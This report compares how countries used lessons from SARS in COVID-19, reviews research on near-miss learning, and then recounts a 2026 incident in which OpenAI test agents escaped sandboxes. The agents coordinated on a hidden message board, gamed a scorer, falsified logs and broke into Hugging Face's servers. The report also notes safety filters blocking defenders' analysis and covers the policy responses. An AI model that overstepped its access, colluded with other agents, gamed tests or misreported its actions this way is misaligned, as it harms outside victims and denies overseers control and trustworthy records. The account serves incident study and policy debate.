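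Australia acted hardly any faster than Canada. Its officers began meeting flights from Wuhan on 23 January, a day after Canada started screening. But on 1 February it barred foreigners arriving from mainland China, which Canada did not do. In mid-March the two countries had similar numbers of confirmed cases. Australia closed its border to almost all foreigners on 20 March, while Canada closed its border in two steps, on 18 and 21 March.

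The bigger difference began in late March, when Australia started holding returning travellers in guarded hotels and its states began closing their borders to one another. When the virus spread from hotel quarantine in Melbourne, the state of Victoria locked the city down for nearly four months, until local infections stopped. Care homes were especially vulnerable in both countries and accounted for about three-quarters of Australia's deaths, but the virus reached far fewer homes there than in Canada.

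New Zealand had one SARS case. It barred foreigners arriving from China on 3 February and most other foreigners on 19 March, the same day as Taiwan, according to Tran and colleagues. It locked down on 25 March, when it had about 200 confirmed cases and no deaths. It then went more than 100 days without community transmission, and its death rate for the year was 5 per million.

New Zealand acted late, but its own epidemic was still at an early stage. The country's remoteness had delayed the virus's arrival, and by March its government had seen China contain the virus and Italy fail to. Countries can evidently learn from an ongoing epidemic elsewhere, provided it does not reach them first. Taiwan could not have waited as long, because its first patient arrived on 20 January.

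### The United States and the United Kingdom

SARS killed nobody in the United States, but the country had more recent warnings. In 2014, during the Ebola epidemic in West Africa, two people caught the disease in the United States, and the public was terrified. The White House set up an office for global health security, and in 2016 officials wrote a step-by-step pandemic playbook. The next administration dissolved the office within two years and did not use the playbook. According to Witek and Schwartz, the government never replaced the more than 85 million N95 masks it had handed out during the 2009 influenza pandemic.

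The U.S. government knew about the risk of a pandemic before COVID-19. In 2019, federal agencies rehearsed their response to a fictional influenza pandemic that began in China. During the exercise, they argued over who was in charge, and states could not work out what equipment was available. A speaker quoted by the National Academies said that the government had never fully carried out its preparedness plans.

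The United States also acted early at the border. It began screening passengers from Wuhan on 17 January, before Canada or Australia, and from 2 February it barred most foreigners who had been in China. But the first official test was faulty, so health workers could not detect the virus spreading in February. The country ended the year with about 1,050 deaths per million. According to a case study published by UCSF (2024), it performed poorly compared with the European Union and "disastrously" compared with East Asia.

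The United Kingdom had four SARS cases. Its pandemic plan, written for influenza, assumed that the virus would spread and aimed to limit the damage. British officials began monitoring flights from Wuhan on 22 January but gave up most community testing and contact tracing on 12 March. The government ordered a lockdown on 23 March and did not introduce a general quarantine for travellers until June. The country's COVID-19 death rate for 2020 was about 1,100 per million. British planners might have learned from a SARS or MERS epidemic that a respiratory virus can be stopped, which is a more specific lesson than the need to be prepared.

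### Islands, borders and state capacity

Island geography, rather than experience with SARS, could explain much of this pattern. Taiwan, New Zealand, Australia and Singapore are islands, and South Korea nearly is, because almost nobody crosses its border with the North. An island has few points of entry, so officials can check or quarantine nearly everyone who arrives. Canada shares the world's longest land border with the United States, and truck drivers and other essential workers kept crossing it throughout 2020.

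Being an island made strict border control easier, but the British government did not choose it, and the United Kingdom had the worst death rate of these countries. Vietnam and Thailand had two of the lowest death rates despite their long land borders.

Border closure may better explain which countries contained the virus. Taiwan, Hong Kong, Singapore, Vietnam, Australia and New Zealand all barred most foreign visitors in March 2020 and quarantined those who still came. Canada and the United States also closed their borders to many foreigners in February or March, but the virus was already spreading inside both countries and neither enforced quarantine as strictly. Closure therefore worked best with supervised quarantine and few infections at home. South Korea contained the virus without a general ban on visitors, so a government that could test and trace fast enough did not need to close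 its borders.

State capacity, the general ability of a government to carry out its decisions, explains less than one might expect. The United States and the United Kingdom are rich, have some of the world's best scientists and ranked near the top for preparedness, but Vietnam controlled the virus better early on with a small fraction of their income per head. Success depended on a narrower ability to find and isolate infected people, and on a government willing to use it before hospitals filled. A country could gain both from experience with SARS or MERS, or by deciding in March 2020 to copy countries that already had them.

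### Which claim survives

The table gives the date when officials first checked or restricted travellers from Wuhan. For mainland China, it gives the date of the first national measures.

| Place | Earlier epidemic | Later reform or plan | First action | Deaths per million, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | SARS, 73 deaths | Single commander, permanent center | 31 December | 0.3 |
| Vietnam | SARS, 5 deaths | Law on infectious diseases | Early January | 0.4 |
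| Singapore | SARS, 33 deaths | National infectious disease center | 3 January | 5 |
| South Korea | MERS, 38 deaths | Tracing powers, faster testing | 3 January | 18 |
| Hong Kong | SARS, 299 deaths | Isolation wards, stockpile, drills | 3 January | 20 |
| Mainland China | SARS, about 350 deaths | Direct reporting, emergency law | 20 January | 3 |
| Canada | SARS, 44 deaths | Public health agency | 22 January | 410 |
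| United States | Ebola scare, 2014 | White House office, since closed | 17 January | 1,050 |
| United Kingdom | None serious | Influenza plan | 22 January | 1,100 |
| Australia | None serious | Influenza plan | 23 January | 35 |
| New Zealand | None serious | Influenza plan | Late January | 5 |

New Zealand and Australia had good results in 2020 without having been through a serious outbreak of SARS or MERS. Such an outbreak may have been necessary for acting in the first days of January, since five places that did so had all suffered from one of the two diseases. But all five are also close to China, and Thailand acted just as fast with very little experience of SARS. Canada, which had suffered from SARS but is far from China, was slow to act. This suggests that exposure to Wuhan explains the earliest responses at least as well as experience of an earlier outbreak does.

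Experience with SARS was not enough to ensure a good response to COVID-19 either. Canada held thorough inquiries and created the agency they recommended, but let many of its other preparations decay. Mainland China passed laws and built a reporting system, but kept the political conditions that discouraged local officials from reporting bad news.

Experience of an earlier epidemic such as SARS helped countries where reforms had given someone authority over the whole response and staff kept practising between emergencies. It helped mainly against the parts of COVID-19 that resembled the earlier disease, so hospitals in Canada and Singapore were ready, but Canada's care homes and Singapore's dormitories were not. The head start mattered more where the virus arrived sooner. Three weeks made a great difference in Taiwan but much less in New Zealand, which confirmed its first case on 28 February.

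## Research on when close calls teach and when they reassure

In the spring of 2003, Taiwan's government took five weeks without an epidemic as proof that its defences worked. Experiments since then suggest that most people would have done the same. When a danger passes without doing harm, people tend to feel safer and take more risk, even if they know they were lucky.

### Judging the lucky manager

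Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, first asked students, NASA employees and NASA contractors to rate the manager of a space project. In one version of the story the manager's decisions led to success, in another they led to failure, and in a third the mission survived only by chance. Participants rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one, but their ratings of the manager who failed were quite different. An organisation that judges managers this way will not investigate what nearly went wrong on the lucky manager's project.

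In the second set of studies, participants ran a simulated Mars rover day by day, deciding whether to drive on in bad weather, which could wreck the wheels, or wait. Dillon and Tinsley's screenshots show that everyone saw the same failure data, but only one group also read a paragraph about earlier near-misses. That group was more inclined to drive on.

This could be reasonable, because an escape is some evidence that the danger is smaller than feared. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that a storm has a 10% or a 40% chance of wrecking the rover, which averages 25%. By Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence, one escape should lower that estimate only to 22%. If the chance is already known, an escape should not change the estimate. Dillon and Tinsley considered whether participants were revising the probability in this way and found that this explanation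 did not fit well. The near-miss made the situation feel less dangerous, but participants did not necessarily lower their estimate of the probability of failure.

### "It almost happened"

The same researchers then studied hurricanes in *Why Near‐Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes* (Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin, 2011). In the first experiment, about 100 people decided whether to insure a newly bought house against floods. One group heard nothing about earlier storms, a second heard of a near-miss the year before, and a third heard of near-misses in each of the past three seasons. According to Newswise's *Disaster near misses can produce sense of security*, people who had heard of near-misses bought less insurance, and some bought none. In a second experiment, those told of near-misses were less willing to evacuate. Experts on risk and natural disasters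 reacted the same way as the general public.

In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (2012), Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin studied when the effect reverses, using three settings: a house in a hurricane's path, a cruise in hurricane season and an oil rig threatened by a storm. People took more precautions after a "vulnerable" near-miss, which they saw as a disaster that almost happened, than after a "resilient" one, which they saw as a disaster that did not happen. A resilient near-miss seems to show that the house or the rig can withstand a storm.

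Whether a close call teaches or reassures usually depends on whether there is some sign of harm. In *Close encounters*, Dillon explains that a storm that leaves no damage makes the next one seem less threatening, while a reminder of what it nearly did counteracts this. She thinks the close call changes how bad people imagine the consequences would be, not how likely they think the event is. If so, better statistics will do little to correct false reassurance.

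People also differ in how they interpret the same near-miss. *A Polytomous Item Response Theory Model for Measuring Near-Miss Appraisal* describes a ten-question scale, developed with 298 respondents, that measures whether someone tends to see near-misses as signs of strength or of weakness. Scores on the scale predicted how people responded to a disaster scenario.

Most of these experiments come from one small group of researchers, and most of the choices participants made were hypothetical. The experiments also cover a narrower kind of event than SARS, because Tinsley and colleagues count as close calls only good outcomes that depended on chance, and exclude last-minute rescues. Luck helped stop SARS worldwide, but so did months of isolation and contact tracing. People who contain an epidemic through hard work have better grounds for confidence than people whom a hurricane happens to miss.

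### After real storms

Field studies have had more mixed results. In 1996 many people in South Carolina evacuated for Hurricane Bertha, which hit North Carolina instead. Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter looked for a "cry wolf" effect in people's responses to Hurricane Fran, which approached later that year, and did not find one. Dillon reports that the needless evacuation played only a minor role in people's decisions about Fran.

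A close call with a hurricane may have made home buyers in Florida more cautious. In *Market responses to hurricanes*, Hallstrom and Smith (2005) studied Lee County, which Hurricane Andrew missed in 1992. They compared price changes in the areas most exposed to storms with those elsewhere, and estimated that the near-miss had lowered values by at least 19%. Andrew had devastated another part of the state, so Lee County's residents could see the damage they had escaped. But insurance also became harder to get in Florida after Andrew, which could have lowered prices even if buyers were no more afraid. In 2022 Hurricane Ian came ashore in Lee County and became the costliest storm in Florida's history, according to *Measuring Price Effects from Disasters Using Public Data* (Contat, Doerner and colleagues, 2024).

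More recent work has not settled whether close calls teach or reassure. *Situational Preparedness Dynamics for Sequential Tropical Cyclone Hazards* (2025) examined six cases between 2020 and 2024 in which one storm followed another in the same part of the United States. It suggests that surviving the first storm might make people complacent, or might lead them to prepare more for the second because they have used up their supplies. *Freezing-Rain Experience and Household Preparedness* cites a clearer case from California, where people whose homes had little damage in the 1989 Loma Prieta earthquake tended to discount warnings of aftershocks. According to *Do social influences, awareness, or experience matter?*, some studies of farmers find that a near-miss makes them more careful, and others find that it makes them less careful.

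AIHA's *Interpreting near misses*, written for safety professionals, calls the research "unequivocal" that people find near-misses reassuring. The experiments support this, but it is too strong for the field evidence, because people often do heed the warning when they can see harm nearby.

### Near-miss reporting in aviation

Airlines have tried harder than any other industry to learn from close calls, partly because they once failed to learn from a clear one. In the autumn of 1974, a United Airlines crew approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, misunderstood the landing procedure, descended too early and narrowly missed a mountain. United warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines. Six weeks later, a TWA crew made the same mistake and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board.

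The United States set up a national aviation reporting system in 1976. NASA runs it, not the regulator, and removes names from the reports. Pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty. The journalists Houston, McClure and Crowe quote a report from a co-pilot who looked out near San Diego and saw a Navy jet filling the window. The two planes passed within about 100 feet of each other. They also found that the number of reports was growing while few staff were available to deal with them. In *Book Review*, an essay on Carl Macrae's study of airline safety, Downer (2017) stresses that such systems depend both on rules that make it safe to admit an error and on investigators who can tell which small deviations matter.

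Even so, airlines learn selectively. Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley (2016), in *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near‐Misses*, used data on American airlines from 1990 to 2007 and found that an airline's safety improved after accidents, including other companies' accidents, and after near-misses in which the danger was obvious, but not after near-misses without clear signs of danger. Madsen told Georgetown University that the event had to fit a recognised category and people had to know that this category had caused accidents before. This is discouraging for new dangers, because airlines were least likely to learn from unfamiliar kinds of close calls.

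In March 2000 a Southwest Airlines jet landing at Burbank, California, ran off the runway, went through a metal fence and stopped near a gas station. The pilots had used a steep, fast approach that had come to seem normal because it had worked before.

Counting close calls does not show what they mean either. Georgetown University's account of the airline study includes one month of data from four airports. No aircraft collided on the taxiways during that month, but they sometimes came within three seconds of colliding. The last column below is calculated from the first two.

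| Airport | Near-collisions | Aircraft interactions | Near-collisions per 100,000 interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memphis | 5 | 16,433 | 30.4 |
| Minneapolis-St. Paul | 6 | 64,607 | 9.3 |
| Atlanta | 21 | 253,360 | 8.3 |
| New York JFK | 8 | 148,883 | 5.4 |

According to the university's text, near-collisions were 31% more frequent at Atlanta than at Minneapolis, but these counts show they were about 11% less frequent. Memphis has by far the highest rate, though that rate is based on five events. A high rate could mean that an airport is dangerous or that its controllers are good at handling planes close together.

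Whether anyone records a near-miss depends on the organisation. Madsen also studied two decades of anomalies on NASA's unmanned flights. According to BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* (2014), staff were less likely to report near-misses when NASA put less emphasis on safety. A drop in reported close calls can therefore reflect less emphasis on safety rather than fewer close calls.

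### When disasters change the law

Governments, unlike airlines, have to agree on a remedy, often against opposition. The political scientist Thomas Birkland studied this in *After Disaster* (1997) and *Lessons of Disaster* (2006). He calls an event "focusing" if it is sudden, fairly rare, concentrated in a particular place or group, and becomes known to officials and the public at about the same time. It must also do harm or reveal the possibility of greater harm in future, so a near-miss can qualify.

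Birkland studied what the US Congress discussed after earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. Attention rose after most large disasters, but new policy depended heavily on who was ready to use that attention. After earthquakes, engineers and seismologists pressed for research and safer buildings. No comparable group of experts did so after hurricanes, and Congress mostly discussed relief for the victims. Congress had argued for more than a decade over who should pay for oil spills when the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska in 1989. It passed the Oil Pollution Act the next year, largely because proposals already existed.

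The nuclear accident at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, in 1979 is the closest of these to a near-miss. Part of the reactor's core melted, but little radiation escaped and no one was killed. Opponents of nuclear power saw a warning, while supporters pointed out that the containment had held. Tinsley and colleagues later found the same two interpretations in their experiments. Congress did little, but within a year the industry had founded an institute to inspect its own plants, and the institute still exists. The companies had a strong motive, since a worse accident at any one plant could have turned the public against all of them.

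Birkland also warns against treating new documents as evidence of learning. Officials under pressure often publish "lessons learned" soon after a disaster to show that they are acting, and some of these lessons are just what an agency already wanted. His evidence comes from a small number of American cases, and he cannot know how they would have turned out without the experts or the draft bills. Still, his account fits Taiwan in 2004, when legislators could build on a provisional statute they had passed the year before.

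### Europe after the 2009 influenza pandemic

In 2009 a new strain of influenza spread around the world, and European governments ordered vaccines and other supplies for a severe pandemic. The virus was milder than they had feared. Laboratories confirmed about 18,500 deaths worldwide. Researchers later estimated the true number at 150,000 to 575,000, but most Europeans noticed little unusual.

Many critics concluded that governments had overreacted. In June 2010 the parliamentary assembly of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation, accused the WHO and national authorities of wasting public money and causing unjustified fear. It also complained that the WHO had concealed the names and possible commercial interests of its advisers. Poland's government looked wise for having refused to buy the vaccine. One of the vaccines also proved to cause narcolepsy, a serious sleep disorder,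 in a small number of children and adolescents.

Despite the mild outcome, an independent review in Britain called the government's response proportionate, because ministers had to decide before they knew how severe the virus would be. Taiwan had activated its command center for the same pandemic and kept the arrangement afterwards.

In France the argument was about vaccines. The health minister, Roselyne Bachelot, had ordered 94 million doses, enough for about 70% of the population to get two each. Fewer than one person in ten was vaccinated, just over 300 people died, and the government cancelled 50 million doses. Both houses of parliament held inquiries in 2010, and Bachelot became known for excessive caution.

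At that time the French state also owned about a billion surgical masks and more than half a billion FFP2 respirators, the European counterpart of the N95. In 2011 an official advisory council recommended keeping respirators for people doing the riskiest work, and in 2013 the government made employers, including hospitals, responsible for protecting their own staff. The respirator stockpile shrank first, because the state let its respirators expire without replacing them.

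France kept its surgical masks until 2018, when tests showed that most no longer met the required standard. Officials had several hundred million destroyed but at first ordered only 50 million new ones, although an expert group had advised that a severe pandemic could require a billion. In January 2020 France had about 117 million usable surgical masks for adults and no FFP2 respirators, and within weeks its hospitals were running short.

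The ridicule of 2010 does not seem to fully explain this, since most of the surgical masks stayed in stock for eight years after the inquiries and then expired. Tight budgets, the transfer of responsibility to employers and a belief that factories could deliver quickly in an emergency also contributed. The memory of 2009 probably mattered indirectly, since no minister wanted to ask for money to replace unused masks and risk being ridiculed as Bachelot had been.

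The size of the reserve also mattered less than French critics later assumed. France had about 1.7 surgical masks per resident in January 2020, only slightly fewer than Taiwan. But French factories were making about 3.3 million masks a week, while Taiwan's could make about 15 times as many per person. Taiwan also had far fewer patients when its masks were scarce.

### Conditions for a formative close call

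The best-supported explanation is that close calls teach when the harm is visible. Visible harm changed people's choices in controlled experiments, and the explanation fits the airline data and the fall in house prices in Lee County. But the experiments measured a single decision shortly after people read about a near-miss, so they cannot show that the effect lasts for years or extends from individuals to governments. In Taiwan, the hospital deaths made SARS hard to mistake for a success.

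People must also be able to tell what nearly went wrong and why they escaped. The airline study supports this directly, but only for one industry. This was hard to tell after the 2009 pandemic, because a mild outcome after expensive precautions looks much the same whether the precautions worked, the virus was weak or the danger never existed. Honest reporting helps, and the NASA study suggests that managers can encourage or discourage it.

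A reform can pass only if somebody has a proposal ready, and it lasts only if somebody is responsible for it. Birkland's cases support the first claim well. The evidence for the second comes from a few national histories, such as the decay of stockpiles in Canada and in France, where responsibility was split among the ministry, its agencies and thousands of employers. These cases are persuasive, but researchers tend to look for a lack of clear responsibility after a failure and may overlook reforms that lasted without anyone in charge of them.

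The evidence is weakest for repeated use. Taiwan kept practising and stayed prepared, but the frequent outbreaks nearby might have kept its officials alert anyway. The review of farmers' experience cites some evidence that people's caution after a near-miss fades with time. That is a reason to practise, but it does not show that practice works. The French masks are a better argument for repeated use. If hospitals had drawn on the national reserve for daily needs and the state had refilled it, the masks would not have sat in warehouses long enough to expire.

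## AI incidents of 2025 and 2026 and what followed them

In July 2026, AI models broke into the computer systems of Hugging Face, a company that runs a website where people share AI models and datasets. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, was testing the models at the time. Of the AI incidents of 2025 and 2026, this one is the best candidate for an event like SARS, because the models harmed an outsider, nobody at OpenAI had told them to, and investigators have published detailed accounts. But the harm was small and mostly invisible to the public, and research on close calls suggests that people easily dismiss such events.

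The models were running as agents, so they could use tools and work through many steps without a person directing each one. OpenAI was testing them on ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. To measure what the models could do, OpenAI had switched off some of the safeguards that its public products have. Each agent should have worked alone in a sandbox, a closed environment cut off from the internet.

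### Two months of warnings

According to the technical report OpenAI published on 26 August, the trouble began with tasks that agents could not complete. On 12 May, during a training run, an agent could not reach a file it needed, so it left a note asking for it in a shared internal service that supplied agents with software. The next day other agents found such notes and began adding their own, using the service as a message board. By 26 May agents had also used it to reach the internet, which was forbidden. Around then an OpenAI team noticed both the messages and the internet access.

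On 27 June a security tool raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym test and the message board, but the on-call team advised that the test did not need to stop. Late on 4 July the agents' heavy use crashed the service, and staff found that agents had taken administrator control of it. Staff took the service offline, rebuilt it, blocked the weaknesses they had found and reported the main one to the supplier. Tests resumed on 7 July, and by the end of the next day agents were back on the internet and had a new message board.

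The close call in early July reassured people, much as five weeks without an epidemic had reassured Taiwan in 2003. The visible damage was an outage, which seemed to be resolved once staff fixed the software flaw. But the larger problem was that agents kept looking for a way out when their tasks were blocked. OpenAI acknowledges that the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know about the message board or understand its significance.

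Leaving the behaviour alone may also have strengthened it. During the weeks when agents had the message board and unintended internet access, OpenAI was training the research model behind most of the attack. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that training sometimes rewarded agents for using unintended methods. One agent copied an answer it was supposed to work out and was rewarded for success.

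### The attack

The fullest account of the agents' conduct is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, an organisation that tests AI models, conducted the investigation with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them used the new message board, and by 13 July they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Many had tasks that were impossible because of errors in the test, and they looked for ways to get the automated scorer to pass them anyway. One agent sent out hundreds of work assignments. Others ran experiments that would probably ruin their own chance of passing but give the rest useful information.

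Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the correct answers. They held them back because a paper about the test led them to think the scorer would also check how an agent had found its answer. OpenAI had set up no such check. Because of this mistake, agents went looking for clues about how the scorer worked, which led to the attack on Hugging Face.

On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face credentials that users had accidentally exposed online, and posted them to the board. On 11 July agents ran their own commands on Hugging Face's servers. In under 13 hours they went from controlling one process to administrator access across several groups of machines. About 700 agents took part. METR looked separately at 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, and found that more than 90% joined. In their written reasoning, the agents acknowledged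 that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but gave the benefit to other agents as a reason to help.

*More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a timeline in which Hugging Face's investigators inferred a slightly different motive, that the agents were trying to steal the test's solutions. METR's explanation, that the agents were trying to learn how the scorer worked, is probably better, because METR could read their reasoning and Hugging Face could not. If METR is right, hiding the solutions would not have stopped the agents.

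### What the agents damaged

Agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, downloaded four private code repositories and collected credentials for several internal services. They also altered a private repository, but the change never reached a release. They opened no customer content except five datasets that appeared to be related to the tests. Hugging Face found no tampering with the public models and datasets on its site.

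The incident also affected OpenAI's own network. Axios reports that agents could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. On 19 July, agents gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's cloud infrastructure. The same day, agents running another model found signing keys that earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain control of the rebuilt service. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its customers' data.

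The damage could easily have been worse, since the agents had far more access than they used. Many of their runs ended early on 12 July, including those of every main coordinator METR identified, and METR does not know why. Activity then fell, partly because the agents had found nothing useful about the scorer, and Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July. A similar group of agents with a more destructive goal would have had the same access, so the five datasets alone don't show that the system held up.

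### Nine days before anyone knew the source

Hugging Face noticed the attack first, with the help of its own AI-based monitoring. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributes the intrusion to an autonomous AI system but says the company did not know which model was responsible. Staff had tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but the models' safety filters blocked requests containing real attack code, so they used a freely available model on their own machines instead. They also reported the attack to the police.

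On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later OpenAI's staff traced an alert about their own network to ExploitGym. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files that agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials, and its investigators had found the name of an OpenAI server. The next day OpenAI (2026) disclosed the connection under the headline "OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation".

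Nine days had passed since agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers, and about eight weeks since an OpenAI team had seen agents using the internet without permission. The credentials would probably have led OpenAI to Hugging Face even without the public disclosure, though confirming the link might have taken longer. If the victim had been a company with weaker monitoring, it and OpenAI might not have noticed until the agents broke something important.

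### Limits of the investigation

METR's inquiry was unusually open for this industry, but OpenAI set many of its terms. Three investigators spent six days at the company, and OpenAI could remove any information not already public. METR says that, apart from the redactions it marks, OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. It used those models, which it calls "often-unreliable", for much of the reading.

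The agreed questions did not cover how training had produced the behaviour, whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate or whether the incident was part of a wider pattern. According to The Decoder, METR has called for independent investigators to trace such misbehaviour to particular training runs, which could take weeks or months. Outsiders can describe what the agents did, but without that work they cannot tell whether OpenAI has fixed the cause.

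Agents had also tampered with some of the records. In at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, a logged command or result differs from what happened. These were small trials, and the agents' reasoning suggests they wanted to fool the automated scorer, not people. Still, the next investigation could depend on logs that agents have learned to falsify.

### Earlier and smaller incidents

In November 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported that a group with ties to China had used Anthropic's coding tool against about thirty targets. An anonymous wiki page, *Mexican Government Multi-Agency AI-Assisted Breach (Gambit Security, Feb 2026)*, discusses this case alongside another in which one person used two AI systems against nine Mexican government targets over about seven weeks. Both cases show that AI makes attackers more productive, which is a reason to improve computer security.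 Because people chose the victims, the cases reveal little about whether developers can control their own models.

The breaches during tests are more like the Hugging Face attack. Axios reports that in the weeks after it, Anthropic and Meta said their models had broken into real systems before release, and Google has also disclosed breaches during tests. Anadolu Agency reported in July 2026, in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, that Anthropic's models had entered three organisations' systems during misconfigured tests dating back to April. So at least one developer had a similar close call before the Hugging Face attack, but the public learned of it only afterwards.

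OpenAI's agents have also been accused of intruding on Australian government websites. The episode is known for its connection to a portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges that the agents accessed non-public data there in June 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. No court has tested the claim. If true, it is another warning from the weeks before the Hugging Face attack.

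Bonta also alleges that OpenAI told his office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, though it had made only 27 cases public. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* points out that this does not mean 80 successful attacks. A high count is hard to interpret, as it is with near-misses in aviation. The gap between the two numbers is more troubling than either one, because other developers can learn only from the cases they hear about.

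### Pauses and delayed releases

OpenAI began disabling ExploitGym soon after the alert of 19 July and blocked it completely on 20 July. By 25 July it had stopped all work with the research model and its derivatives. In August it paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, and delayed its next model, Astra. It began releasing Astra on 3 September, AFP reported, 44 days after disclosing the attack. Anthropic says in its August post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

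OpenAI also announced longer-lasting changes. It is moving risky tests into stronger sandboxes, monitoring models' written reasoning more widely and drawing up rules on who may stop an experiment. These rules resemble Taiwan's main reform after SARS, which settled who could give orders in an epidemic. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach.

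The changes had an early test on 20 September, when an agent escaped its sandbox during a training run and contacted an outside chatbot. According to IBTimes UK's account of California's complaint, OpenAI detected this within minutes, but the run continued for another two hours before staff stepped in. Under OpenAI's August plan, staff who receive an alert should pause the activity if they cannot rule out a real problem within 30 minutes. If the complaint is accurate, the response failed even though the monitoring worked, as on 27 June.

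The Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* that OpenAI then paused training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. On 28 September Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the release of a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra. These decisions must have cost OpenAI money, so they are better evidence of concern than a statement would be. But the pause was voluntary, and OpenAI can decide when to end it.

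### Promises to the White House

On 29 September President Trump and six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary, the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. A company that ignores it may be embarrassed but will not be fined under it, whereas a Taiwanese hospital can be fined for turning away patients it must accept.

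Gizmodo reported in October that Trump had chosen Jay Clayton to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force". The force could become a standing body, but a later president could close it, as happened to the White House office for global health security set up after the Ebola outbreak.

### Bills, inquiries and lawsuits

Some measures that look like responses to the attack began before OpenAI disclosed it. The governor of Illinois signed a law on audits of AI developers on 6 July, five days before agents ran code on Hugging Face's servers. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, is investigating several AI companies, and Axios reported in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* that the inquiry had started before the disclosure.

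Two US House members introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July, two days after the disclosure. It would require developers of the largest models to keep the ability to shut them down, and to report serious incidents within 15 days. The Department of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown, and defying an emergency order could bring penalties of up to $20 million a day. The bill might not have covered the attack that gave it momentum. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the bill leaves out incidents during structured testing and applies only to systems that companies offer to others. The Hugging Face attack began in a test and mainly involved a model that OpenAI never meant to release.

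On 26 November the bill was still in committee. Another proposal, the FRONTIER Act, grew out of a draft written in June, before the attack brought it new attention. Its Democratic co-author was rewriting it in November to expand incident reporting and let states keep stricter laws. In September two other House members proposed security standards for AI agents (Sabin, 2026, *Lawmakers unveil new bill to secure AI agents*). Politicians moved fastest where they already had a proposal, as in Birkland's study of American disasters.

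A Senate subcommittee held a hearing on 30 September. Its chairman, Josh Hawley, argued that developers should pay for the damage their systems cause. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, declined to appear. The day before the hearing, an advocacy group had sued OpenAI in California, asking a court to bar its agents from entering other people's systems without permission. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit".

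The largest legal threat so far is Bonta's own lawsuit, filed on 16 November. He accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about safety and calls its testing a public nuisance, a legal term for conduct that endangers a whole community. He wants a court to order changes and make the company give up profits from the alleged misconduct, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI says it has been open about the incident. In CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, the company says the suit singles it out over a problem "identified by every major AI lab". Any court order would bind OpenAI but not its competitors.

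In November, members of both parties also formed a House caucus on AI safety. It plans to gather facts quickly after an incident and advise Congress (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). That would be useful, but a caucus cannot order a company to do anything.

| Date in 2026 | Response | Kind | Did the attack prompt it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 July | Illinois audit law | Binding law | No, it came first |
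| Before 21 July | Federal Trade Commission inquiry | Investigation | No, though it may have widened it |
| 20 to 25 July | OpenAI stops ExploitGym and the research model | Temporary | Yes |
| 23 July | AI Kill Switch Act | Bill in committee | Probably |
| August | Training pauses, Astra delayed | Temporary | Yes |
| September | Second OpenAI pause, GPT-6.1 Astra shelved | Temporary | Partly, after further incidents |
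| 29 September | White House accord | Voluntary | Probably in part |
| 16 November | California's lawsuit | Undecided | Yes |
| November | House caucus on AI safety | Standing group without legal powers | Probably in part |

The only binding law in the table came before the attack. The steps most clearly caused by it are temporary or undecided.

### Compared with the pace after SARS

Taiwan's permanent reforms were also slow, so this is not yet a failure. The table below shows how long each reform took after Taiwan's epidemic ended on 5 July 2003, and the date that falls equally long after 13 July 2026, when Hugging Face shut the agents out.

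| Step in Taiwan | Date | Equivalent date after the Hugging Face attack |
|---|---|---|
| Communicable Disease Control Act rewritten | 20 January 2004 | Late January 2027 |
| National Health Command Center approved | 16 August 2004 | Late August 2027 |
| National Health Command Center opened | 18 January 2005 | Late January 2028 |

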